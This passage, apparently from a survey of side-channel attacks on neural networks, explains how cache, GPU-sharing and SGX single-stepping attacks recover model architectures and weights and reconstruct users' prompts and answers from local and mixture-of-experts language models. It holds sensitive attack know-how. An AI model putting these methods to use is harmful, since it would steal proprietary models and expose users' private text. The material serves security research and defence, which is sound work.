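Cache Telepathy recovers sizes by observing the library that the framework calls. Libraries that perform GEMM and related operations follow a common standard, BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms). Yan and colleagues studied the open-source OpenBLAS and Intel's closed-source MKL.

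For the earlier example layer, with its 56 × 56 × 64 input and 64 filters of 3 × 3, the framework processes one image by multiplying a 3,136 × 576 matrix by a 576 × 64 matrix. In the frameworks that Yan and colleagues analysed, a batch of five images would produce five such multiplications in a row, so the attacker can also infer the batch size from their number.

Matrices of this size don't fit in the fastest caches, so OpenBLAS cuts them into blocks and works through the blocks in three nested loops. The number of passes through each loop is the size of one matrix dimension divided by the block size, rounded up. With the block sizes on Yan and colleagues' machine, the example layer gives these numbers:

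| Dimension | What it represents | Size | Block size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | positions in the output | 3,136 | 512 | 7 |
| k | inputs to each output value | 576 | 256 | 3 |
| n | output channels | 64 | 16,384 | 1 |

The attacker can count the passes because OpenBLAS copies each block into a compact buffer before multiplying it. The function itcopy copies blocks of the first matrix, and oncopy copies the second matrix in strips of 24 columns. In each pass of the k loop, the example layer causes one call to itcopy, three to oncopy (64 / 24, rounded up) and then six more to itcopy. This pattern repeats three times.

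The number of passes gives only a range. Seven passes of the m loop could mean any size from 3,073 to 3,584. To narrow it down, the attacker uses the fact that OpenBLAS divides the remaining rows equally between the last two passes. Here, the first five passes handle 512 rows each and the last two handle 288 each. If running time is proportional to the number of rows, the last pass takes 288/512 = 0.5625 times as long as a full one, and the attacker can calculate

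m = 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136

Similarly, the k loop has one full pass of 256 and two passes of 160, which add up to 576. Three strips put n between 49 and 72 columns. Yan and colleagues assume that the number of filters is a multiple of 64, which leaves only 64.

The attacker then infers the layer's filter size from the matrix dimensions. The matrix width k equals the number of input channels times the filter area. If k is 576 and the previous layer had 64 output channels, the filter area is 576 / 64 = 9, so the filters are 3 × 3. The attacker needs the previous layer's channel count because a width of 576 could also come from 576 channels with 1 × 1 filters.

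It also distinguishes two layers that DeepSniffer couldn't tell apart, the example layer and one with a stride of 2 and 256 output channels that produces the same number of values. The second layer's matrices would be 784 × 576 and 576 × 256, so in each pass of the k loop, OpenBLAS would call itcopy twice instead of seven times and oncopy eleven times instead of three. However, Yan and colleagues can't distinguish a stride of 2 from a pooling layer that shrinks the data by the same amount.

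The method is less precise for small matrices. If m is at most 1,024 or k is at most 512, the attacker has no full-sized pass for comparison and can infer only a range of values. The example layer's k of 576 is just large enough to avoid this. For smaller layers, Yan and colleagues rule out values that would make the filter width a fraction.

To find the connections between layers, they measured the time between multiplications. A shortcut lengthens this time by adding an operation, and it can only join layers whose outputs have the same dimensions. These two clues were enough to reconstruct the first of ResNet-50's four kinds of module. In the last two, the layers finished too quickly for the extra time to be detectable.

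### How many candidates remain

Yan and colleagues measured success by how many architectures still fit the trace. In the first version of their study, from 2018, they reported that the attack on OpenBLAS cut the candidates for VGG-16 from over 10^35 to 16.

The first of these numbers depends on which layers are counted. It assumes that the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. Each convolutional layer can then have any of 32 filter counts and 11 filter widths, which makes 352 combinations. In the 2018 version, Yan and colleagues multiplied the possibilities for all 16 layers of VGG-16, many of which are repeats. In the published version, they counted only the five distinct layers, which gives 352^5, or about 5.4 × 10^12. Both versions leave 16 candidates. That number is a better measure of the threat, because the attacker has to train each candidate to see which performs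 like the original. Yan and colleagues estimated that training all 16 would cost about $2,000.

| Library and method | VGG-16 candidates | ResNet-50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

To attack MKL without its source code, Yan and colleagues analysed the compiled library and found the same pattern of calls as in OpenBLAS. They then ran increasingly large multiplications and noted when the number of passes went up, which revealed the block sizes. But MKL handles small matrices in a single loop, without copying blocks first. Prime+Probe produced no useful information about that loop, and ResNet-50 contains many small matrices. The 2018 version stated that Prime+Probe was as accurate as Flush+Reload but showed network results only for Flush+Reload.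 The later measurements support the accuracy claim for OpenBLAS but not for MKL.

Prime+Probe is noisy partly because the processor doesn't always evict the victim's line when the attacker refills the set, so one call can look like several. Yan and colleagues reduced this noise by watching code inside loops, which runs many times per call and leaves a long burst in the trace. They discarded bursts that were short or came at irregular intervals. Their test conditions were favourable because the victim ran on a single thread of a four-core workstation. A server that spreads one multiplication over several cores, or runs several networks at once, would produce a more complicated trace.

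### Why NASPY watches the BLAS library

DeepRecon's attacker has to know the victim's framework and its version, because an update can move or change the functions to watch. *NASPY* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by watching only itcopy and oncopy in OpenBLAS, because TensorFlow, PyTorch and a company's own framework can all pass their matrix multiplications to the same BLAS library. In terms of g_E, the attacker has to match less of the stack.

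NASPY targets networks designed by neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best. These networks contain operations that the earlier attacks didn't cover, such as separable convolutions, which process each channel separately before combining them. The networks also follow less familiar patterns, so an attacker can't fill gaps by recognising a VGG or ResNet block.

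Lou and colleagues therefore trained a model to translate the sequence of calls into a sequence of operations. A raw trace has more than five million entries, nearly all of them empty. They kept only the entries where OpenBLAS called one of the two functions and recorded the time since the previous call, which left about 5,000 entries. They also scaled the times relative to one another so that faster and slower processors would produce similar traces.

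Pooling layers and simple shortcuts never call GEMM, so they appear in the trace only as gaps. The model has to identify them from the length of the gap and the operations on either side. To make this easier, Lou and colleagues marked the gaps between operations in the training data, and marked the shorter gaps within an operation differently.

The better of two models combined a recurrent network with the CTC decoder that DeepSniffer uses. Lou and colleagues trained it on traces from randomly generated networks and tested it on 30 new networks from three search methods. Its average LER was 3.2%, compared with 11.3% for the other model, a transformer. With 30% random noise in the traces, the rates rose to 11.5% and 20.8%.

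The model also recovered most layer settings with about 98% accuracy, although some of these depend on convention. For example, Lou and colleagues assume the usual padding for each filter size and guess pooling window sizes from common values.

The cache trace doesn't show how the operations connect. Lou and colleagues found that this matters little to an attacker who only wants a network that performs as well as the victim's. They kept the recovered operations, connected them at random and trained the result. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, five such networks were 96.4% to 96.8% accurate, compared with 96.8% for the original. Networks whose operations were also random averaged 91.9%. An attacker who wants the exact connections still has to record addresses on the memory bus, as in DeepSniffer.

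### When the library or processor differs

Lou and colleagues report results only for PyTorch 1.8.0 with OpenBLAS 0.3.13, so their argument that the framework doesn't matter still needs a test on a second framework. The attack also requires the victim to use the BLAS library that the attacker watches. PyTorch can send a convolution to Intel's MKL-DNN instead, in which case an attacker watching OpenBLAS would see no calls. A network compiled into a standalone program may not use a shared library, a case the later DeepCache attack addresses.

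OpenBLAS sets its block sizes to suit the processor's caches, so the same layer can take a different number of passes on different processors. If the block size for m were 256 instead of 512, the example layer would need 13 passes instead of 7. An attacker who knows the processor can look up the right block sizes or measure them on a similar machine, but guessing them wrong will produce the wrong layer sizes.

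How well Prime+Probe works also depends on whether the last-level cache is inclusive. In an inclusive cache, every line in a core's private caches also has a copy in the shared last-level cache. When the attacker evicts that copy, the processor removes the private copies too, so the victim's next call has to reload the line into the shared cache, where the attacker can detect it. A non-inclusive cache, which Intel has used in its main server processors since 2017, doesn't require a shared copy. The victim's code can stay in a private cache while the attacker fills the shared one, so the form of Prime+Probe that Yan and colleagues used may miss repeated calls. Flush+Reload depends less on inclusion because the flush instruction also clears the private caches.

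### Reading the text of local language models

Matrix multiplication doesn't expose users' inputs to these attacks, but a language model's embedding lookup does. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by looking up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The text therefore determines which rows the program reads.

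Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used Flush+Reload to monitor this table while a language model ran on the user's own computer. Most programs for running such models map the model file into memory, so another program that opens the same file shares the table with them. A fast read of one row shows that the model has just processed the corresponding token. The attack also exposes the model's output, because each new token goes back into the model to produce the next.

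The attacker wants to read the user's private text. They can already open the model file, so neither the architecture nor the weights are secret.

The user's question and the model's answer look different in the trace. The model processes the question all at once, which causes a dense burst of reads in no reliable order. It then writes its answer one token at a time at a nearly constant rate, about 100 per second in one example. A read that doesn't fit this timing is probably noise, and a gap means that a token is missing from the trace. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to correct the answer using this timing, and a second to put the words of the question in order using the answer. They trained both on artificial traces, so they didn't have to profile the victim's system.

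In tests on five models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and TII, the average character similarity between the reconstructed and original text was 94.8% for answers and 82.7% for questions, where 100% means identical text. Long questions were much harder to put in order, and similarity fell to between 32% and 34% for those of roughly 200 tokens, although the reconstructions still mostly conveyed the right topic. The attack worked on all ten frameworks tested when the model ran on the CPU. It worked on nine when the model ran on a GPU, because those nine still look up tokens on the CPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers, which does the lookup on the GPU, where the CPU's caches can't reveal it.

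On recent Intel processors, noise nearly made the attack fail. These processors predict which data a program will need and fetch it early, and they fetched almost every row that the attacker was monitoring. Standard Flush+Reload recorded about 5.6 million false reads per second until Gao and colleagues changed how their program stored the addresses.

A newer attack, described in *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need to share the model file. It targets the step that turns each output token back into text, which uses a table in the victim's private memory. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the shared code of the tokeniser, the library that performs this step, to detect when it is about to look up a token, then uses Prime+Probe on the small L1 cache to see which cache sets the lookup touches. The attacker's program must run on the same physical core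 as the victim's, because Weiss and colleagues found the last-level cache too large and slow to search in the time available.

The L1 cache has only 64 sets, while the models Weiss and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so thousands of tokens can look alike. A classifier given a single measurement identified the correct token less than 1% of the time. The researchers instead sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn the sequence of groups into plausible text. Another language model rated 56% to 87% of the reconstructed answers as equivalent in meaning to the originals for general conversations, and 78% to 93% for medical ones.

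Here the attacker uses the shared library only to decide when to measure. To learn which measurements correspond to which tokens, Weiss and colleagues had to send 250 specially designed queries, or about 7,650 ordinary ones, to the victim's running program. Hugging Face's tokeniser can arrange its table differently each time it starts, so a profile built on another machine or before a restart may not match.

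## Observing another tenant's network on a shared GPU

Watching a CPU's caches reveals little about the arithmetic that a GPU performs. An attacker can observe that arithmetic without a probe by running a program on the same GPU as the victim's network. GPUs are expensive, so their owners often divide them among several customers or programs. What the attacker can observe depends on how the owners divide them.

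### Three ways to share a GPU

By default, an NVIDIA GPU gives one program all of its processors for a short period, called a time slice, and then moves on to the next program in the rotation (Kim, Lim and colleagues, *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, 2026).

Taking turns wastes capacity when a program needs only part of the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several programs run at the same time by sending them through one server process. MPS accepts only programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing, so a graphics program on the same GPU still takes turns with the CUDA programs.

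Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of NVIDIA's server GPUs since the A100 generation, divides the hardware itself into partitions. Each partition has its own resources, including slices of the L2 cache (Gu, Levine and colleagues, *Behind Bars*, 2026). NVIDIA advertises the partitions as completely isolated, and its confidential computing features build on that isolation.

| Mode | How tenants share the GPU | What an attacker might observe |
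|---|---|---|
| Time slices | one program at a time uses the whole GPU | how long the victim's turns last, and the cost of switching |
| MPS | kernels from several programs run together | competition for processors, caches and memory |
| MIG | each tenant has its own part of the hardware | any resource that MIG fails to divide |

### Early attacks with performance counters

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) built what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks between two programs on a GPU. They considered Prime+Probe virtually impossible on GPUs, because thousands of threads share small caches and the attacker can't tell which thread evicted a cache line. Other researchers have since built cache attacks on GPUs, but the targets Kim and colleagues list for these attacks are browsers, keystrokes and encryption, not neural networks.

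The 2018 attack instead used performance counters, which record totals such as the number of cache misses and memory transactions. A program could read the counters only for its own kernels, but under MPS the victim's kernels ran alongside the attacker's and competed for the same hardware. When the victim's data pushed the attacker's data out of the cache, the attacker's count of cache misses went up.

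The victim program trained a small network from a standard set of GPU benchmarks. Naghibijouybari and colleagues varied the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and ran the program ten times at each size. During each run, the attacker's program launched one kernel after another and read the counters after each. A classifier trained on these readings identified the input layer's size with 88.6% precision. This shows that a network's dimensions can affect another program's counters, but the attacker learned only the size of one layer in a network whose design they already knew.

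NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. In 2020, Wei and colleagues got around the restriction with an attack called Leaky DNN. According to Kim and colleagues, the attacker installed an older driver that lacked the restriction in their own virtual machine. The victim was training a network in another virtual machine on the same GPU.

In Leaky DNN, the two programs took turns running on the GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) attributes the leak to the overhead of switching between them, which affected the attacker's counter readings. From these readings, the attacker could infer the types and order of the network's layers, as well as settings such as layer size. Wei and colleagues tested the attack on two image classifiers, ZFNet and VGG16, and on a simple network of fully connected layers.

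Like DeepSniffer, Leaky DNN reconstructs a network from its parts, so in principle it can recover a design that the attacker has never seen. Many later GPU attacks instead pick the victim's network from a list that the attacker has profiled in advance, which is much easier. Picking one network out of 20 requires at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, while picking one of the 5.4 × 10^12 candidates in Yan and colleagues' search space for VGG-16 requires about 42 bits. An ordinary classifier also always chooses from its list, so it will identify a private design as whichever known network looks most similar.

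### Timing the victim's turns

In the attack that Kim and colleagues developed, the attacker's program runs a single thread through an empty loop and measures how long the loop takes to finish. If the GPU interrupts the loop to give the victim a turn, the measured time includes that turn. The attack doesn't need performance counters or competition for a shared cache.

For this to work, the loop has to be slightly longer than a time slice. NVIDIA doesn't publish the length of a slice, so Kim and colleagues measured it by making the loop gradually longer while another program repeatedly ran a 1.8-millisecond matrix multiplication. Loops of up to about 2 milliseconds took as long as they did on an idle GPU. Slightly longer loops took about 2 milliseconds more, because they used up their slice and had to wait for the other program. The running time jumped again at about 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 milliseconds,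 as the loop began to need a third, fourth and fifth slice.

Kim and colleagues therefore chose a loop of 2.5 milliseconds. The GPU runs it for about 2.1 milliseconds, switches to the victim, then returns to finish the last 0.4. This places one of the victim's turns between two of the attacker's, hence the "sandwich" in the attack's name. Switching adds about 0.2 milliseconds, so

measured time ≈ 2.5 ms + victim's turn + 0.2 ms

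For example, a measurement of 3.2 milliseconds means the victim held the GPU for about 0.5 milliseconds. The attacker repeats the loop thousands of times to get a trace of how long the victim's turns last.

The trace doesn't show what the victim did during a turn, when it may have run several short kernels. If a kernel takes longer than a slice, the GPU splits it, and the attacker may measure either the full slice or the remainder. While the victim trained a ResNet, most measurements fell between 4.5 and 5.0 milliseconds. Subtracting the time spent on the loop and on switching leaves 1.8 to 2.3 milliseconds, so the victim used nearly the full slice in most turns. Much of the information must therefore come from the shorter turns and from how often the pattern repeats. VGG-13, which has two more layers than VGG-11, produced a longer repeating pattern, and adding batch normalisation made it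 longer still.

Kim and colleagues tested whether these patterns could identify which of 20 PyTorch networks the victim was training. The networks were eight VGGs, eight ResNets or ResNet variants, and four versions of ShuffleNet, a design for devices with little computing power. For each network, they recorded 100 epochs, or passes through a set of 4,000 training images, and trained an LSTM classifier on the traces. They then tested the classifier on new single-epoch recordings.

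The classifier's average F1 score was 94.40% across three consumer GPUs from successive generations, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090. The F1 score combines how often the classifier is right when it names a network with how often it recognises that network when the victim trains it. The average barely changed with the training data, from 94.8% when the victim used the same images as the attacker's profile to 94.0% when it used different ones.

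Kim and colleagues tested only whether the attacker could recognize 20 networks it had already profiled. They didn't try to recover the layers of an unfamiliar network. They set up the attack separately for each GPU, so the results don't show whether a profile from one GPU would work on another. Training repeats the same steps many times, which helps the attacker. A network that answers occasional queries would give the attacker fewer repetitions.

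Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable because they also take turns using it. On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three copies of a background program and tested every combination of background work during profiling and during the attack.

| Background work | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Same number of copies in profiling and attack | 85.87% |
| Different numbers of copies | 67.67% |
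| All nine combinations | 73.74% |
| Worst case: profiled with one copy, attacked with three | 50.16% |

Even the worst score is far above the 5% expected from guessing, but the drop shows that the profile has to match the other activity on the GPU as well as the software and the chip. Kim and colleagues point out that an ordinary user can estimate this activity with NVIDIA's monitoring tool, which shows how many programs are running and how busy the GPU is. An attacker could therefore prepare several profiles and choose the closest. However, the background programs in the test were all copies of a single program, and a mixture of customers' programs would be harder to imitate.

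The sharing mode matters more than noise. Under MPS, two CUDA programs don't take turns, so the attacker's loop runs without interruption and the attacker learns nothing about a network. The attack still works under MPS against a web browser, which uses the GPU for graphics. Kim and colleagues also expect MIG to stop the attack, because each partition schedules its own work.

### What MIG partitions still share

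*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found two resources that MIG leaves shared on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so the system moves a page of data to the GPU's memory once the GPU has read it often enough.

The hardware counts the GPU's reads from each 2 MB region of the CPU's memory to determine which pages to move. When a count reaches 256, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last. There are only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and all MIG partitions share them. If a set is full, a newly accessed region replaces an old one.

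Nazaraliyev and colleagues demonstrated this sharing with two programs in separate partitions. The first program read a page 254 times, two short of the threshold. The second then read several hundred pages of its own. When the first program read its page twice more, the page usually stayed where it was, because the second program's pages had taken over that page's counter. The result was the same with and without MIG. An attacker can therefore use the counters much as Prime+Probe uses cache sets.

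This method distinguished ten general computing benchmarks with about 94% accuracy, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues first had to modify the victim programs to keep their data in CPU memory. Their results on language models come from the other shared resource, the driver.

In the tests, each tenant had a MIG partition and a container, which runs a program separately from others but on the same operating system. All the containers shared one GPU driver. When one tenant's program is allocating memory or starting work on the GPU, the driver may take longer to move another tenant's page. The attacker's program can measure this delay by counting the reads it completes between reaching the threshold that triggers a move and the move itself. On an idle system, the count is 20 to 30. The attacker triggers one move after another to record how busy the victim keeps the driver.

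Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded 100 traces of each of 20 language models, each with about 3 billion weights or fewer. Their best classifier identified the model with an F1 score of 93.7%. They also trained a classifier on traces from a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on traces from a GH200 at Lambda, a commercial provider, where the driver and CUDA versions were different. It identified the model correctly 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They rescaled each machine's measurements separately to allow for differences between the machines, so an attacker would need multiple traces from the victim's machine.

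As in Kim and colleagues' attack, the classifier picked from a fixed list. The test between providers relied on the burst of driver activity when a model loads. A company serving a model may load it once and keep it running for days, so an attacker who arrives later would miss this burst. It isn't clear how well the rest of the trace identifies a model.

### Estimating how much text a model processed

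Once the attacker knows which model is running, they can also use the driver delays to estimate the total number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. Longer answers take longer because the model writes them one token at a time. When the program finishes, it releases its GPU resources, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the trace. The attacker estimates the token count from the position of this pattern.

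Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. Their estimates of the token count were off by 4.6 tokens on average, for totals from 23 to 146. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a one-word answer from a paragraph, but they don't reveal any of the words.

The test conditions made the task easier than it would be on a busy server. The model handled one prompt at a time, and the program shut down after answering. A server that keeps running doesn't produce the shutdown pattern after each answer, and one that handles many prompts together mixes their timings. The held-out traces also came from the same 20 prompts as the training traces. The model was also slow, taking about 0.3 seconds per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to roughly 1.5 seconds. The same timing error on a system that writes 100 tokens per second would be about 150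 tokens.

### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider them a security issue. Its reasons were that the leak is coarse and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection that carries data between the processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that the attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. They argue that on systems with several GH200 modules, tenants can still delay each other through the driver and memory-management operations.

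Their answer addresses NVIDIA's second reason but not its first. The attacks they carried out against language models are indeed coarse, revealing only a model's name and an approximate length. They suggest that the shared counters could also reveal how many times a victim accessed a region of memory, to within 5%, but present this as a direction for future attacks. Still, even a coarse leak contradicts the claim that MIG isolates tenants completely.

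The GH200's driver arrangement is partly specific to that system. On other platforms, NVIDIA can give each tenant a virtual GPU with its own driver, but it doesn't offer this for Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. But separate drivers may not prevent leakage. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another recent attack, MIGraine, that works across MIG partitions even when each tenant has a virtual GPU. Other research found that partitions share some of the hardware that translates memory addresses, and Gu and colleagues present an attack on the partitioned L2 cache. MIG removes some ways of observing another tenant, including the time-slice attack, but leaves others open.

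### When the words determine which parts of the model run

The GPU attacks described so far reveal more about a network than about its users. Many recent language models can also expose their users' text, because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but it means the user's words determine which parts of the model run.

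*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this leak mainly in DeepSeek-V2 Lite. The model has 26 mixture-of-experts layers, each of which sends every token to six of its 64 experts. The attacker already knows the model and can run a copy of it, so the attack targets the user's text instead of trying to identify or reconstruct the network.

While the model reads the prompt, it groups the tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. The attacker can't see which token went where, only how many each expert received. For expert *i* and a prompt of *N* tokens, this expert load is

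L_i = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,N

where S_i,t is 1 if the router sent token *t* to expert *i*, and 0 otherwise. A prompt of 50 tokens causes 300 assignments in each layer, or about five per expert on average, but the distribution depends on the subject. Ding and colleagues compared prompts about the common cold with prompts about haemophilia and found significantly different loads for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Prompts about two kinds of cancer differed for only 85.

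An attacker can learn more from the answer, because they can find out which six experts each token used. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts out of 64, and the model makes this choice in every layer, so the combination can be specific enough to identify one token among tens of thousands.

Ding and colleagues measured the expert loads on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with performance counters. One kernel runs once for each expert, and its number of threads is proportional to the number of tokens sent to that expert. The counters also show which program launched each kernel, so the attacker doesn't confuse the victim's kernels with other tenants' work. But the method works only where the administrator lets ordinary users read these counters.

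One attack uses the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small memory that stores recent translations of memory addresses, to infer which experts the model used for each output token. The attacker fills the TLB with their own entries, waits for the model to produce a token, and then times a read from each expert's weights. A fast read suggests that the model has just used that expert. The attacker and the victim must share the memory that holds the model, and the attacker must take a measurement between tokens.

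Each TLB entry covers 32 MB, which can include weights from adjacent experts, so an inactive expert sometimes looks active when its neighbour is used. In one example, the model used experts 60, 62 and 63, and the attacker wrongly added 61. Overall, the method identified the active experts with 94.3% accuracy.

The attacker still has to turn these patterns into text. Ding and colleagues ran the model on their own machine, recorded the router's choices directly, and trained classifiers to link them to illnesses or output tokens. The router's choices don't depend on the chip, so the attacker can build this reference profile without copying the victim's hardware. Profiling took about an hour for the prompts and 193 hours, across three collections of text, for the answers.

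When the prompts were short health records with fixed wording, the GPU attack was 99.8% accurate at identifying which of 116 illnesses each prompt mentioned. It also recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the model's answers to a set of general writing tasks. Many of the wrong tokens were close in meaning to the right ones, such as "home" for "house".

The classifier was less accurate on free-form prompts, identifying the illness in 56.5% of short prompts and 68.8% of long ones, even with the expert loads recorded directly from the model. Accuracy also depended on the subject of the profiling text. When Ding and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection and tested it on another, it recovered between 68% and 86% of the answer tokens, compared with over 91% within the same collection. Training on all three collections together removed most of this gap.

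Other users of the same model add noise to the TLB measurements. With one competing copy of the model on the GPU, accuracy in identifying the active experts fell from 94.3% to 85.1%, and with three copies it fell to 68.3%. A busy shared server would therefore be a harder target than the nearly idle machine in the main tests.

The leak also depends on the design of the model and the software that runs it. With TinyMixtral, which has only four experts per layer, the attacker identified the illness in just 9.5% of short free-form prompts. DeepSeek-V2 Lite ran its experts one at a time on a single GPU, so the attacker could read each expert's load from a separate thread count. An inference engine that handled several experts in one kernel would remove those separate counts. Ding and colleagues left models spread across several GPUs to future work, but suggested that traffic between the GPUs could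 also reveal the router's choices.

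## Networks in enclaves and networks compiled without shared libraries

The attacks on CPU caches and GPUs work because the victim's network shares something with the attacker's program, such as a library file, a cache or a processor. An owner can reduce this sharing by running the network in an enclave, which shares no memory with other programs, or by compiling it into a standalone program that contains all its own code. The attacker can still prepare by studying the library inside the enclave or the compiler that produces the program, because both are standard.

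### What the host can observe of an enclave

Flush+Reload needs shared memory, so it doesn't work against Intel's enclave technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The non-inclusive caches of recent server processors also make Prime+Probe harder. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) adds that Intel obscures the processor's power readings when SGX is on, because researchers had used those readings to extract networks.

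The host's operating system controls when the enclave runs. It can set a timer to interrupt the processor, and each interrupt pauses the enclave until the operating system lets it resume. SGX-Step, a public research tool, triggers interrupts so quickly that the enclave usually executes only one instruction between them, which researchers call single-stepping.

The operating system can measure how long each instruction in the enclave took. It also manages the tables that map the enclave's memory, so it can tell which 4 KB page the instruction used. It can therefore take measurements much more often than the cache attack by Yan and colleagues, which took one every 2,000 cycles.

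### From instruction timings to layers

Park and colleagues used single-stepping to recover the architectures of networks in SGX enclaves. Their attacker controls the operating system and can send queries to the network. The attacker knows nothing about the network's design, but knows which open-source library and version it runs on and has a copy of the library's machine code to analyse.

A single timing provides little information, because most instructions take only a few cycles and the measurements are noisy, but a series of timings is more distinctive. The attack therefore uses the timings to identify functions, then identifies the smaller blocks of code inside them, and finally uses both to identify layers.

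In the preparation stage, the attacker runs 300 randomly generated networks in an enclave and records ten traces of each. The traces don't line up exactly, because sometimes two instructions or none run between interrupts. Park and colleagues aligned the traces by page number. If most traces contained three timings in a row on one page and another trace contained two, they left that trace out of the average for that page.

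A classifier trained on these averages then assigns each of the victim's timings to a function. For Darknet, a small library written in C, Park and colleagues merged functions that looked alike, leaving 33 groups. Removing the repeats turns millions of labels into a short list of functions. One function runs at the start of every layer, so the attacker can divide the list into layers and count them.

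The functions called in each layer indicate its type and some of its settings. For example, Darknet rearranges a convolution's input into a matrix before the multiplication, but skips this step when the filters are 1 × 1. The list of functions therefore distinguishes 64 channels with 3 × 3 filters from 576 channels with 1 × 1 filters, although the matrix is 576 values wide in both cases.

The attacker finds the sizes by examining the basic blocks inside each function. A basic block is a run of instructions that always execute together, because no jump enters or leaves it partway through. Park and colleagues modelled each function as a hidden sequence of basic blocks, each with a known number of instructions and a typical pattern of timings. They then searched for the sequence that best fitted the trace, allowing only the jumps they had seen in training.

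The number of times a block repeats gives the number of passes through a loop. In the example layer introduced at the start, the loop that adds the biases would run once for each of the 64 filters. The attacker then calculates the stride and padding from the input, filter and output sizes.

Park and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random networks in each of three libraries. They measured accuracy as the share of layer types and settings that the attack identified correctly.

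| Library | Average accuracy | Worst network | Filter counts correct | Max-pooling window sizes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 96% | 71% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 89% | 58% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 83% | 72% |

The attack found the right number of layers in every network. Max-pooling settings were harder to recover because they affect only one function, while most other settings leave evidence in several functions.

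The random networks used for testing followed the same 24 arrangements of layers as those used for training. But Park and colleagues also recovered most of LeNet and VGG-7, two published designs that don't follow those arrangements. Adversarial images made on the recovered LeNet fooled the original 57.8% of the time, compared with at most 34% for images made on four other published networks.

### How much the attacker has to know

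The attack's strongest assumption is that the attacker knows the library and its version. The classifier learns the timings of particular machine code, and a person has to work out which function begins a layer and which loop corresponds to which setting. Park and colleagues write that an attacker must repeat this manual work when the version changes, though similar source code reduces it. Elsewhere they describe the method as independent of software versions. That is true of the measurement, since any instruction takes time, but they didn't test whether a classifier trained on one version works on another.

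For SGX, the assumption is often realistic. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) notes that an enclave's code is not secret by default. SGX protects the data the owner loads after the enclave starts, such as the weights. The owner can also load the code in encrypted form, but this takes extra work and, according to the paper, only adds a reverse-engineering step for the attacker.

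The size of the network is a more practical limit. A Darknet trace in the tests contained about 4 million timings on average. The example layer needs about 116 million multiplications per image, so even if each instruction did eight of them, this layer alone would take about 14 million instructions. Park and colleagues averaged fifty traces of each victim, on a desktop computer with one core reserved for the enclave and the clock speed fixed. The host can arrange such conditions, but recording a large network this way would take far longer.

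### Weights from the same enclave

Spielman and colleagues found that single-stepping can also reveal weights through the activation function, which a layer applies to each of its sums (ReLU is one example). The matrix multiplication doesn't expose the weights. Many activation functions calculate an exponential, and SGX's math library takes shortcuts for extreme inputs. Above about 88.72, the result is too large to store and the exponential function returns after 17 instructions. Below about −103.97, it returns after 18. Inputs in between need the full calculation, which takes many more.

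An attacker who can choose the network's inputs can search for the exact input at which the instruction count changes. Suppose a neuron has one weight *w* and a bias *b*, and the count changes at inputs of 44 and −52.345. This gives two equations:

44*w* + *b* = 88.72

−52.345*w* + *b* = −103.97

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *w* = 2, so *b* = 0.72. A neuron with more inputs requires one equation for each weight and one for the bias.

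Spielman and colleagues tested this on a network with 11 inputs that predicts insurance costs, running in the microcontroller version of TensorFlow. They recovered all 1,100 weights and 100 biases of its first layer. About 20 queries per weight were enough for an average error below 1%, and the attacker didn't need to see the network's outputs.

Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can't freely choose the inputs to those layers. For example, the sigmoid function only produces values between 0 and 1, which may be too small to push the next layer past a threshold. The first layer is protected in the same way if the program rescales inputs before using them. The attacker must also know the architecture, which Park and colleagues' attack provides.

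### Stopping the interrupts

Intel has developed a countermeasure, AEX-Notify, that lets an enclave run its own code each time it resumes after an interrupt. That code prepares the memory pages the enclave is about to use, so the host can no longer reliably stop the enclave after one instruction. Park and colleagues expect this to block their attack. But AEX-Notify requires support from both the processor and the enclave's software. Intel's development kit includes it, while most other popular kits do not.

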